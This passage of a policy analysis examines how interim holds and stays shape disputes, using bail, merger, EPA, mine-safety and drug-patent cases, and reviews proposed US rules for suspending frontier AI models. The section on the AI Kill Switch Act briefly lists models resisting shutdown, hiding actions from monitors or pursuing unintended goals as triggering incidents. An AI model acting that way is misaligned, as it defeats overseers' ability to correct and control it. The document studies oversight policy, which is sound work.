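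Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They want regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests. That seems sensible, although models are improving so quickly that regulators may have to act before the tests are good enough.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring drugmakers to prove to the FDA that their drugs work had greatly reduced the number of new drugs and had done patients more harm than good. Economists still dispute how much of the decline the law caused. But withholding an AI model could also do harm that is hard to see, because a security team that never received the model cannot easily point to an attack the model would have helped prevent.

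A government could adopt something like the clinical hold without creating a licensing system for AI. The FDA does not formally approve most drug trials. It has 30 days to object and can intervene later if something goes wrong. The criticisms of approval are weaker against a temporary hold, because officials would not have to certify that a model was safe for every use.

A regulator that placed a similar hold on an AI model would have to specify whether it covered the weights, the public service or only the safeguards. A developer can change the service while keeping the same underlying model, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5. A drug company that changes a trial has to show the FDA the new plan before the hold ends. For a model, the regulator would have to specify which changes would be enough to let the developer ask for the hold to be lifted.

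## Does the interim rule decide the final outcome?

The interim rule often decides the final outcome. Some interim orders make waiting so hard on one side that it gives in, and others last longer than what the parties were fighting over. The best evidence comes from criminal courts, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail. For companies, the evidence is mostly individual cases, which support the same conclusion but much more weakly.

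### Waiting for trial in jail

Courts convict people who wait for trial in jail more often than people who wait at home. That could be because judges detain the defendants with the most evidence against them. To test whether detention itself matters, economists compare defendants who got strict bail judges with defendants who got lenient ones, since defendants get whichever judge is on duty. If courts convict the first group more often, detention is the likely cause, as long as the bail judge affects the case in no other way.

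*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) applied this method to about 422,000 cases from Philadelphia and Miami. In Philadelphia, six bail judges rotated through all the shifts, and other judges handled the trials. About 58% of detained defendants were convicted, and release after the first hearing lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points. Most of that drop came from guilty pleas, which fell by 10.8 points.

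Someone in jail on a minor charge may be able to go home at once by pleading guilty and accepting a sentence of time already served. Fighting the charge could mean more weeks in jail, even if they would win. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that detention weakens defendants' bargaining position, particularly when they face less serious charges and have no recent offences.

*Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2018) used the same method, also in Philadelphia, and found that detention made a conviction 13% more likely. The extra convictions came largely from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped. *The Unintended Impact of Pretrial Detention on Case Outcomes* (Leslie and Pope, 2017) applied the method to nearly a million cases in New York City.

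Koppel, Bergin and colleagues (2022) also studied New York in *Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes*, using data on people arraigned in 2016. Of the 63 judges in the study, the most lenient detained 18% of defendants and the strictest 51%. The researchers counted any period of detention, while some earlier studies counted only people who had failed to post bail within three days.

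| Place and sample | Increase in convictions | Increase in guilty pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia and Miami, about 422,000 cases | 14 points | 10.8 points |
| Philadelphia alone (Stevenson) | 6.2 points | 4.7 points |
| New York, nearly a million cases | 13 points, for felonies | 10 points |
| New York, about 80,000 people arraigned in 2016 | 24 points | 23 points |

The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. Stevenson's 13% is a relative increase, equal to about 6 percentage points. Koppel and colleagues cite it as 13 percentage points, which makes the earlier results look more alike than they are.

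All of these estimates apply to borderline defendants, the ones a lenient judge would release and a strict judge would detain. That makes them more relevant here, because a disputed classification is usually a borderline case too.

But the extra convictions are not all mistakes. Dobbie and colleagues had data on missed court dates only for Philadelphia, where release raised the chance of missing one by 15.6 percentage points. Some guilty people probably escaped conviction by not appearing. The studies show that the interim decision changed the verdict, but they don't show which verdict was right.

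Bargaining is also only part of the explanation. In Chile, plea bargains resolve about 59% of the cases that go to trial, compared with 95% in the United States. Dominguez and Lazcano (2025), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Sentencing Outcomes*, still found that detention raised the chance of a conviction from 53% to 76%, mainly because detained defendants were more likely to reach a sentencing trial. After a 2016 reform allowed plea bargains in robbery cases, detention's effect on robbery convictions grew by 29 points, while its effect for other crimes hardly changed. That fits the bargaining explanation, but the reform also lengthened sentences for robbery and restricted the agreements that let defendants avoid trial.

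Sometimes the interim order takes the place of a final judgment. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* describes a review of detention requests in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. Of the people whom judges ordered detained, 43% later had their cases dismissed or never faced prosecution. In 37% of the cases where a judge ordered detention, prosecutors dropped the charges only after the person had been jailed, typically for about 120 days. These people were not necessarily innocent, since prosecutors can drop a case because a witness disappears, but jail before trial was the only punishment they received.

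### Why a company might settle too

A company under a hold faces a similar choice. Suppose a 60-day hold on the invented model from the expected-loss example costs its developer $5 million a day. The regulator offers to lift the hold immediately if the developer accepts safeguards that will cost it $200 million over the model's life. The developer thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and would have to accept the same safeguards if it lost.

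Fighting would cost $300 million in lost sales, plus a 20% chance of paying the $200 million anyway, for an expected cost of $340 million. The developer should therefore settle for $200 million, even though it expects to win. If the model could stay on sale during the dispute, fighting would cost only $40 million on average, and the developer should refuse the offer. With the hold in place, it should fight only if it expects a ruling within 32 days.

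The settlement would look like an admission that the regulator was right, even though the developer's evidence was equally good in both cases. Anthropic's settlement in June 2026 can be read this way, since the company added a classifier to block a technique it considered minor. Sarepta's decision to stop shipping Elevidys, three days after it refused to stop, can be read the same way. Neither case proves that the pressure of waiting was decisive, because both companies also wanted good relations with the agency involved.

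The percentages from the bail studies don't apply to companies. The typical defendant in Philadelphia and Miami had earned less than $7,000 in the year before the arrest, and fewer than half could post bail even when it was $5,000 or less. A large developer has lawyers and income from other products, and no one is jailed while it contests a classification. It may also fight the classification because the regulator will classify its next model under the same rule. A start-up with one model and a few months of cash is closer to the defendant's position.

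The regulator can also come under pressure to settle. If a disputed model stays on sale, the developer can wait comfortably while officials worry about what users are doing with it, so the regulator may accept a weak compromise.

### Mergers abandoned after an injunction

Merger cases give more direct evidence about companies. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wants to stop a merger, it often asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction while its own administrative judge considers whether the merger is legal. The companies usually abandon the merger once a court grants the injunction.

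In June 2015 a judge blocked the food distributor Sysco from buying its rival US Foods. Sysco cancelled the deal six days later, about three weeks before the FTC's own trial was due to start, and paid US Foods a $300 million termination fee. Staples and Office Depot announced the end of their merger on the day they lost their injunction case in May 2016. Companies find it hard to delay a merger for another year because financing and contracts expire and employees start to leave.

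Refusing an injunction can be just as decisive. In July 2023 a judge declined to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, and the companies completed the deal that October. The FTC dropped its case in May 2025 after losing an appeal over the injunction.

Whole Foods' purchase of its competitor Wild Oats shows how little a later correction may achieve. A judge refused to block the deal in August 2007, and Whole Foods completed it within two weeks. An appeals court found the following summer that the judge had made a mistake, but by then Whole Foods had begun closing and converting stores. In the 2009 settlement, it agreed to sell the Wild Oats brand, 13 working stores and the leases of 19 closed ones, which fell well short of recreating the company it had bought.

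The interim ruling ended the dispute in these examples, but it may not have changed who would have won. Judges often grant merger injunctions after several days of testimony, and companies may give up because the ruling convinced them they would lose again. The bail studies can separate the effect of the interim decision from the strength of the case because chance determines which judge a defendant gets. Nobody has a comparable experiment for mergers or for holds on AI models.

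### Two rules for power plants

Two rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had very different outcomes, although the Supreme Court eventually ruled against the agency on both. One remained in force during the litigation, while the Court suspended the other.

An EPA rule limited mercury and other toxic pollution from coal and oil power plants, which had to comply by 16 April 2015 unless they had an extension. In *Michigan v. EPA*, decided that June, the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. The ruling came after the deadline and left the rule in force, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects EPA Rulemaking Process for Power Plant Emissions Standards*.

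Plant owners had already spent much of the money on pollution controls. Environmental Defense Fund's *Supreme Court Holds EPA Must Undertake Additional Analyses* cited a consultancy's estimate that about 70% of the US coal fleet had installed controls by the April deadline. The group supported the rule and had reason to emphasise how many plants were ready. According to Modern Power Systems, the same consultancy counted 142 gigawatts of coal plants with extensions until April 2016, nearly half the fleet's capacity. The two figures overlap, so some of the plants in the 70% were probably still finishing the work.

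The U.S. Energy Information Administration found that owners added pollution controls to 87 gigawatts of coal plants between January 2015 and April 2016, and retired nearly 20 gigawatts. About a quarter of those retirements took place in April 2015, the month of the original deadline, so the legal victory that June was little use to the owners of those plants.

The states that had won the case kept trying to stop the rule. In December 2015 the D.C. Circuit sent it back to the EPA without cancelling it, according to a court filing by the Environmental Defense Fund (2016). The states argued that compliance had already cost utilities billions of dollars, but Chief Justice Roberts refused to block the rule the following March, according to Legal News (2016). The EPA then completed a cost analysis and reaffirmed its decision, so the rule survived even though the agency had lost the case.

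Opponents of the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants, used this history to ask the Supreme Court for a stay. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Twenty-Six States Appeal to Supreme Court To Stay EPA’s Greenhouse Gas Rule* quotes their argument that *Michigan* "starkly illustrates the need for a stay". Legal Planet's *DC Circuit Denies Stay of Clean Power Plan* (2016) reported that the D.C. Circuit had denied them a stay on 21 January 2016 because they had not met the "stringent requirements".

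On 9 February the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2016) suspended the plan until the litigation ended. The vote was five to four. Justice Scalia, who was in the majority, died four days later, and a tied vote would have left the plan in force.

The stay kept the plan from ever taking effect. The D.C. Circuit heard the case but did not decide it before a new administration repealed the plan in 2019. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022, three years after the repeal, that the EPA had lacked the authority to adopt it.

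This comparison supports the idea that interim orders matter, but the orders weren't the only difference between the two cases. The mercury rule required equipment by 2015, while the carbon limits would not have started until 2022. Even without a stay, the new administration would probably have repealed the carbon plan, but states and utilities would have spent money preparing for it in the meantime, as they had for the mercury rule.

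The Clean Power Plan aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions from power plants to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. The industry passed that mark in 2019 without the plan, though emissions might have fallen further under it. Coal's share of US electricity had already dropped from 39% in 2014 to 28% in early 2016, which the U.S. Energy Information Administration attributed to cheap natural gas and the cost of environmental compliance. Wind and solar later replaced more coal power.

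An interim order can therefore decide what happens to a rule without determining whether the problem the rule was meant to address gets better or worse. Similarly, a hold on one AI model might do little for public safety if three other developers release equally capable models during the dispute.

### How often early decisions miss the eventual winner

If interim decisions often become final in practice, their accuracy matters. In *Nken v. Holder*, the 2009 case about stays of deportation, Justice Kennedy complained that nobody had given the Court figures on how often people who received stays went on to win. In *Justice on the Fly*, Marouf, Kagan and Gill (2014) collected such figures from 1,646 later immigration appeals.

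Of the 82 people who asked for a stay and eventually won, judges had refused a stay to 39, or 48%. An appeals court also denied Nken a stay, then ruled in his favour after the Supreme Court sent the case back.

A refusal was not necessarily a legal error, since the test also includes irreparable harm and the public interest. But in asylum and torture cases, where a strong claim usually implies a risk of serious harm, judges had refused stays to 15 of the 34 people who eventually won. The study counted any order sending a case back to the immigration authorities as a win, and did not establish how many of the 39 people the government deported.

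The legal test made a difference. Some appeals courts used the sliding scale, under which severe harm can make up for a weaker case.

| | Courts using the sliding scale | Other courts |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual winners who were refused a stay | 27% of 41 | 67% of 42 |
| Eventual losers who received one | 46% of 308 | 12% of 632 |

If the other courts had matched the sliding-scale rates, they would have protected about 17 more of the people who won and granted stays to about 215 more of those who lost. That is roughly 13 delayed deportations for each additional winner protected, which is worthwhile if a wrongful deportation is more than 13 times as bad as a delayed one. That seems easy to accept for someone facing torture. For an AI hold, the ratio would depend on the model.

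There were few eventual winners, and the courts differed in other ways. The Third Circuit rejected the sliding scale but granted stays to all seven of its eventual winners and to only 15% of the eventual losers. Courts may therefore be able to deny fewer stays to eventual winners without granting many more to eventual losers, although seven cases are too few to show how.

Part of the problem is that the first decision comes before anyone has developed the arguments. Government lawyers also had trouble judging cases this early, and initially opposed a stay in 33 of the 44 cases they later asked to send back for reconsideration. Marouf and colleagues recommend a short automatic stay while judges read the request, and quick dismissal of obviously flawed appeals.

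A judge or regulator looking at a new model would face similar difficulties, because laboratory studies would be unfinished and the meaning of the threshold would be in dispute. The 48% figure is a good reason to doubt that a quick prediction of the winner will be reliable, though it doesn't estimate how often they would be wrong.

### When the model is out of date before the ruling

No study has measured how interim decisions affect disputes over frontier models, so their importance here can only be inferred from these other fields and from the speed of AI development. If a model stays close to the frontier for six months, a hold like the one on Fable 5 in June 2026, which lasted 18 days, would take up about a tenth of that time. The EU's General Court took eight months to decide ByteDance's case, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which reached the courts in March 2026, was still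 unresolved in late November. A hold as long as either case would cover all six months.

In an eight-month dispute, the interim decision would determine who bore most of the loss, because the final ruling would come too late to change it. A developer whose model was withheld could release it after winning, but many customers would already be using something better. If the model had been public during the dispute, a regulator that won could withdraw it, but attackers would already have had access when it gave them the greatest advantage.

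This applies less to models that remain useful after newer ones overtake them. Businesses often keep an older model because it is cheap or because they have built software around it, so its developer would still benefit from a late victory. Open weights can also remain dangerous for years if they lack the safeguards of newer models. A final ruling against the developer could then support fines or compensation, but it couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

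A late ruling can also affect the next model, depending on what the court decides. If the court holds that an agency must explain its evidence before ordering a hold, every later developer benefits. But a ruling only that one model's test scores fell below a threshold may be of little use by the time it is issued. Settlements create even less precedent, so a developer that settles to get one model back on sale may face the same question with its successor.

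## Does suspending a classification encourage companies to contest it?

If contesting a classification automatically postpones its consequences, a company may gain by contesting even when it expects to lose. US mine safety provides a detailed test of this. For more than 20 years, a coal company could help keep a mine out of a stricter category by appealing the citations that would have put it there.

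### The pattern-of-violations label

Congress created the "pattern of violations" category in 1977, the year after explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. Inspectors had repeatedly cited Scotia for serious violations (legally, "significant and substantial" ones), which the company fixed and then let recur. The new law let the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Labor Department, put a mine in this category. MSHA would then have to order miners out of any area where it found another serious violation, and the mine would keep the label until it passed an inspection without one.

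The law did not specify whether a citation under appeal counted towards a pattern. In 1990 MSHA decided to count only final ones. A company that contested a citation before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, therefore kept it out of the count until the case ended. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) reports that commenters warned that companies would challenge every serious citation. MSHA replied that such a severe sanction required clear notice of which citations it would use.

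MSHA did not put any mine in pattern status between 1990 and 2007, so coal companies had little to postpone by contesting penalties. They contested only 5 to 7% of penalties between 2000 and 2005, according to Roberts (2010), who spoke for the miners' union in *Testimony before the House Committee on Education and Labor*. This low rate made the warning look mistaken for years.

### The surge after 2006

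Three mine disasters killed 19 people in early 2006, and Congress responded with a law that raised penalties. In 2007 MSHA increased most other fines and began to screen mines for patterns with a computer program. Main (2010), in *Statement of Joseph A. Main*, gave Congress these figures as head of the agency:

| Year | Violations cited | Share contested | Fines proposed | Share of fines contested |
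|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 128,000 | 6% | $24.9 million | 29% |
| 2006 | 140,000 | 7% | $35.1 million | 35% |
| 2007 | 145,000 | 15% | $74.5 million | 54% |
| 2008 | 174,000 | 24% | $194.2 million | 69% |
| 2009 | 175,000 | 27% | $141.2 million | 66% |

The review commission could not keep up. Its backlog grew from 2,100 cases in 2006 to about 16,000 in February 2010, according to the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Reducing the Growing Backlog of Contested Mine Safety Cases* (2010). The fines in dispute came to about $195 million, more than the commission's combined budgets since 1978. Contested cases that ended in 2009 took an average of 587 days, up from 374 in 2006, so contesting led to longer delays as the backlog grew. The committee's chairman cited an MSHA estimate that 48 mines, with more than 6,000 miners, would probably have faced tougher sanctions without the backlog.

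Main believed that some companies might be contesting citations to delay a pattern finding. They also had a financial reason to contest, because settling a contested case typically cut the fine by almost half.

Watzman (2010), in *Testimony of Bruce Watzman*, blamed MSHA for the rise in contests on behalf of the National Mining Association. He argued that companies had to file formal contests because the agency had stopped holding informal meetings about citations. MSHA formally ended most of those meetings in February 2008, after the contest rate had already doubled, but Watzman said the agency had in practice stopped scheduling them for most of 2007. The higher fines, the new screening and the loss of the meetings all came within about a year, so we cannot tell from the national figures how much each contributed.

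Ten corporate groups accounted for 39% of the contested violations in the backlog. In 2009 Alliance Resource Partners contested 31% of its violations, while a smaller Kentucky group contested 76% under the same rules. The violations Alliance contested carried 74% of its proposed fines, so it evidently chose the more expensive ones. Serious violations tended to bring larger fines and also counted towards a pattern, so a company trying to save money would have contested many of the same citations as one trying to avoid the label.

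### How many contests had merit?

Roberts reported that in 2009, judges dismissed or the government withdrew 4 to 11% of litigated penalties in the two most common categories of serious citation. Main reported that MSHA and the commission threw out only about 0.5% of all citations a year, but that figure understates how often contests succeeded because most citations were never contested.

Even that figure doesn't measure the main dispute, because companies usually accepted that a violation had occurred and argued about how dangerous or negligent it was. If a company got a citation downgraded from "significant and substantial", the violation stayed on its record but stopped counting towards a pattern. Between 2007 and 2009, MSHA's district managers recommended nine mines for pattern status. Six avoided it after the Labor Department's lawyers or the commission changed some of their citations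 or orders.

A downgrade does not prove that the inspector was wrong, because a government lawyer may give up a claim that is true but hard to defend. Roberts complained that inspectors could rarely attend the meetings where officials reconsidered their citations. But about 55% of coal inspectors had joined since July 2006, and some of them surely made mistakes. The figures are good evidence that companies contested more when contesting became more rewarding, but they do not show how many of those companies were right.

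Companies also took extra time when they could get it from MSHA without a dispute. A mine warned of a potential pattern faced a decisive inspection within 60 days, or within 90 days of submitting a written improvement plan. Most companies submitted a plan. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that MSHA did not approve the plans or check that companies carried them out, and that the plans it accepted ranged from a one-page memo to more than 80 pages.

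### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy. Massey had contested 3,741 violations in 2009, more than any other company. MSHA had never put the mine in pattern status, even though it had long-standing ventilation problems and an inspector had twice ordered miners out of working areas in January because air was flowing the wrong way.

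The immediate reason the mine received no warning in October 2009 was an error in the screening program, not the rule that excluded contested citations. Eight days after the explosion, the Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010) disclosed that the program had failed to count eight citations that Massey had not contested. With those included, the mine would have qualified for a warning even with the contested citations left out.

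Even with a warning, Upper Big Branch would probably have avoided pattern status. A warned mine could do so by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30%, and Upper Big Branch cut its rate by nearly 65% between October and December without a warning. The department concluded that the error had no effect on the disaster. That seems right about the mine's formal status, but a warning would also have brought closer attention from senior officials. The explosion came three months after the improvement, so one quarter with a lower violation rate was poor evidence that the mine was safe.

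Massey defended its contests by arguing that citations are judgment calls that even a conscientious inspector could get wrong (Insurance Journal, 2010). That June, a commission judge ruled that MSHA could not place another Massey mine, Tiller No. 1 in Virginia, in pattern status, so at least some of the company's objections succeeded.

### Ending the delay

MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) abolished the warnings and let the agency count citations as soon as inspectors issued them. Mining companies objected that constitutional due process entitled them to an independent hearing before a sanction that could make a mine unprofitable. MSHA answered that the Supreme Court allows officials to act before a hearing when public safety is at stake, if prompt review follows. A company could ask the commission for temporary relief only after MSHA had ordered miners out of part of the mine at least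 once. The commission would then consider the request within 72 hours.

The industry had better evidence for keeping the warnings. Of the warned mines that stayed open until the next evaluation, 94% cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30%. MSHA replied that the improvement often faded. Within about two years, 13 of the 62 mines had worsened enough to warrant a second warning.

Patriot Coal's Brody mine in West Virginia tested the new rule. MSHA gave it the label in October 2013 on the basis of 54 citations and orders, which Patriot contested. Brody asked for temporary relief and didn't get it, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's 2015 decision in the case. In November 2014 a judge threw out the notice because MSHA had not identified the specific criteria for a pattern, according to Engineering News' *Judge dismisses pattern of violations notice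 at Patriot’s Brody mine* (2014). The full commission reversed him the following year. Brody had the label for a year before the judge ruled in its favour, whereas under the old rule it could have stayed out of the category during the dispute.

MSHA's tougher regime as a whole probably worked, but it is much harder to say what ending the delay contributed. ISHN's *Commission decision reinstates MSHA's POV authority over Brody Mining* reports that annual screenings flagged 51 mines in 2010 and one in 2015, while serious violations fell by about 40% at the 200 mines with the most. But these figures start three years before the new rule and cover a period when the coal industry was shrinking. The backlog had also fallen to 10,730 cases by January 2013, before the rule took effect and after Congress had paid for more judges.

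### When a contest also postpones the repair

Mine operators always had to fix a hazard, even while contesting the citation, and Watzman used this to argue that the backlog did not endanger miners. Most other American workplaces have the opposite rule. Under section 659(b) of title 29 of the U.S. Code, the deadline for correcting a hazard does not start until a final order, as long as the employer contests in good faith and not solely to gain time or avoid a penalty. A factory owner can therefore leave a machine unguarded for months while contesting the citation. If the danger is imminent, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can ask a federal court to intervene.

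Despite this generous rule, employers have generally contested only about one in ten of the OSHA inspections that led to citations. That is a lower rate than in mining, though the comparison is rough because MSHA counts citations rather than inspections. The difference suggests that a pause leads to many contests only when it postpones something expensive. OSHA's fines have usually been modest, many repairs are cheap, and employers can meet officials informally before they have to file a contest.

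Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced the Protecting America's Workers Act, which would make employers fix serious hazards while they contest a citation, unless the tribunal granted a stay. Supporters argue that workers should not bear the risk while a case is pending, and that employers can use the delay to bargain for a smaller fine by offering a prompt repair. Business groups answer that an employer who has already rebuilt a production line gains little from winning, and that most contests are brought in good faith.

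Congress has not passed the bill. The business argument is strongest for large, irreversible changes, which the proposed stay would address. It is weaker for ordinary repairs, because mining companies have for decades had to fix hazards first and argue later, and their trade association cited this as a strength of the system.

### Drug patents and the 30-month stay

Patent law lets a drug company delay a competitor's product by suing. Under a 1984 law, a generic drug maker can apply to sell a copy before the original's patents expire if it argues that they are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the FDA normally cannot give the copy final approval for 30 months, unless the generic maker wins sooner. The brand-name company gets this delay without having to show that it will probably win, which a preliminary injunction would require.

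The FTC's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002) covers 104 drugs whose patents generic makers had challenged. The brand-name companies sued over 75 of them. Generic makers won 73% of the disputes that courts decided. Many other suits had settled or were still pending, so the share of all suits that were weak could be different.

The better evidence of strategic behaviour comes from eight drugs whose makers listed additional patents with the FDA after a generic company had applied, then sued again and obtained further stays. The extra stays added 4 to 40 months to the original 30-month stay. In 2003 Congress largely ended the practice by limiting brand-name companies to one stay per generic application.

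The remaining stay seems to matter less than its length suggests. Kannappan, Darrow and colleagues (2021), in *The timing of 30-month stay expirations and generic entry*, studied drugs that first faced generic competition between 2013 and 2020 and found that the stays had usually expired years before the generics went on sale. Other patents, settlements and the FDA's own review can all keep a generic off the market longer than the stay does. Companies clearly used extra stays when the law offered them, but an automatic pause may not determine the outcome when something else causes a longer delay.

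### If an objection paused a model's classification

Suppose the extra duties for a high-risk model cost its developer $1 million a month. Contesting the classification takes a year and costs $2 million in legal fees, and winning would save $12 million the following year. If an objection pauses the duties, the developer saves $12 million during the dispute and comes out $10 million ahead even if it is certain to lose. If the duties continue, as they do in the EU, contesting is worthwhile only if the developer has more than about a 17% chance of winning.

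A pause would also become more attractive as disputes piled up. If the backlog stretched the case to two years, a developer with no chance of winning would gain $22 million. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator would never face 16,000 cases, but it might have so few people able to judge the evidence that a few large disputes could occupy them all.

A good-faith requirement like the one in workplace law would do little to prevent this. When careful studies disagree about whether AI helps novices with biology, almost any developer can make an honest argument that its model falls below the threshold. Keeping the duties in force during the dispute avoids the problem, but a developer with a good case may never recover the $12 million it spends on compliance.

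An automatic hold would create the opposite incentive. The developer would want a quick decision, while the regulator would already have the result it wanted and would lose little by waiting. Mine safety has no close parallel to such a hold, but it shows how slowly an agency can work without a deadline. MSHA took nearly 13 years to write its first pattern rule. An inspector collected coal-dust samples at Upper Big Branch on 15 March 2010, and the laboratory, which had no time limit for such tests, finished testing them two days after the explosion.

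Staff shortages can have the same effect. In two of its screenings, MSHA limited how many mines each field office could consider for warnings, because monitoring them took so much work. As a result, ten mines received no warning. If every disputed model were on hold by default, a shortage of evaluators would keep safe models off the market while they waited for review.

The 30-month patent stay at least has an end date, but it would outlast several generations of frontier models. A hold that expired after a few weeks would give the regulator a reason to hurry, but it would also tempt a developer to withhold test results until it ended. Patent law addresses this by letting the court shorten or lengthen the stay if either side fails to help move the case along.

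## Which interim rules have been proposed for frontier models, and how would each work?

Members of Congress and AI companies have proposed several procedures for taking a dangerous model off the market, but none had become law by early December 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more action once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist. The two House bills described here will expire if the current Congress does not pass them, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

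### Shutting a model down after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict a model or shut it down after a "covered incident". Such an incident occurs when, outside testing, a model resists a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, pursues a goal that nobody intended, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A dispute about a capability threshold would not qualify, and on the public evidence, the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 order would not either.

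GovInfo's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) records that Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and shows the bill in committee.

After an order, the developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a missed deadline counts as a refusal. The agency's review therefore ends within about a week, but the order has no end date. The developer can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not assign the burden of proof or specify whether the order remains in force during the court case. The ordinary test for stays would presumably apply, so the developer would have to show that it was likely to win.

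Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, four times what the hold costs the developer in the earlier hypothetical. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could cut off certain accounts and leave everyone else connected. Under the bill, the Secretary would also consider requiring developers to be able to move customers' operations to a backup or an earlier model. That would reduce the losses of businesses that had done nothing wrong.

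### An order that expires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not require an incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The procedure runs as follows:

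- **Day 0.** The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
- **By day 10.** The developer may apply for an expedited hearing.
- **Within 30 days of the application.** The Secretary holds the hearing and decides.
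- **Day 45 at the latest.** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. After a hearing, it lapses seven days after the decision if that comes sooner.
- **The next 90 days.** The final order runs. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts.

A developer that applies on day 1 should therefore have a decision by day 31, and the provisional order lapses by day 38. The Secretary cannot gain time by ignoring the application, because a final order must come after the decision and while the provisional order is still in force. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

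At the hearing, the Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary appoints the hearing officer, so the department largely judges its own case. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the final order is issued, except on a constitutional claim. Those 45 days are about a quarter of the six months a model might spend near the frontier.

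After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which must move as quickly as possible. Suing does not pause the order. The judge may suspend it only after finding it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and so may not be able to weigh the harms as courts usually do. The bill also sets no limit on renewals, so a hold could last for years if the Secretary kept making new findings.

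The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one from June 2026 would be unenforceable if it cited such a risk. A government that wanted to avoid the procedure might give a different reason, such as the risk from foreign military intelligence that the Commerce Department cited in June.

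One of the bill's definitions excludes information that the public can already get from sources other than general-purpose AI models. Anthropic therefore could not have used this exclusion by showing that eight other models produced the same exploit, though it might have relied on a separate clause about help that is "not publicly available". Because other models don't count, the baseline for marginal risk does not rise every time a company releases a new one.

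LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill pending in committee since July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill supplies the text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from the same sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks and bar states from regulating model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act is the later text and the better guide to how the sponsors would handle a contested order.

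### What the developers have proposed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying Advanced AI Framework (2026) gave lawmakers a range of options for doing this. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the outside evaluator lacked independence or access, or if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

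The framework also lists ways to limit the agency's power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for every remedy. In an emergency, it could act before going to court, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework does not specify how long that period is, who bears the burden of proof, or whether other orders stay in force during a challenge.

Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. A model would stay on sale if the developer and its evaluator both placed it below a threshold, even if the government's testers disagreed. This fits poorly with the comparison to aircraft, because an aviation regulator judges for itself whether a plane is safe.

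In October, Politico published a draft bill based on these ideas, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The bill's threshold is about the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before the model faced any restriction. The court could then halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026).

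Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The department would surely describe that harm anyway, but a judge might give more weight to the harms the statute names.

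OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and Khan (2026) examined it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint apparently gives outside evaluators no power to block a release. If so, a model whose risk classification is disputed would go on sale unless another authority intervened.

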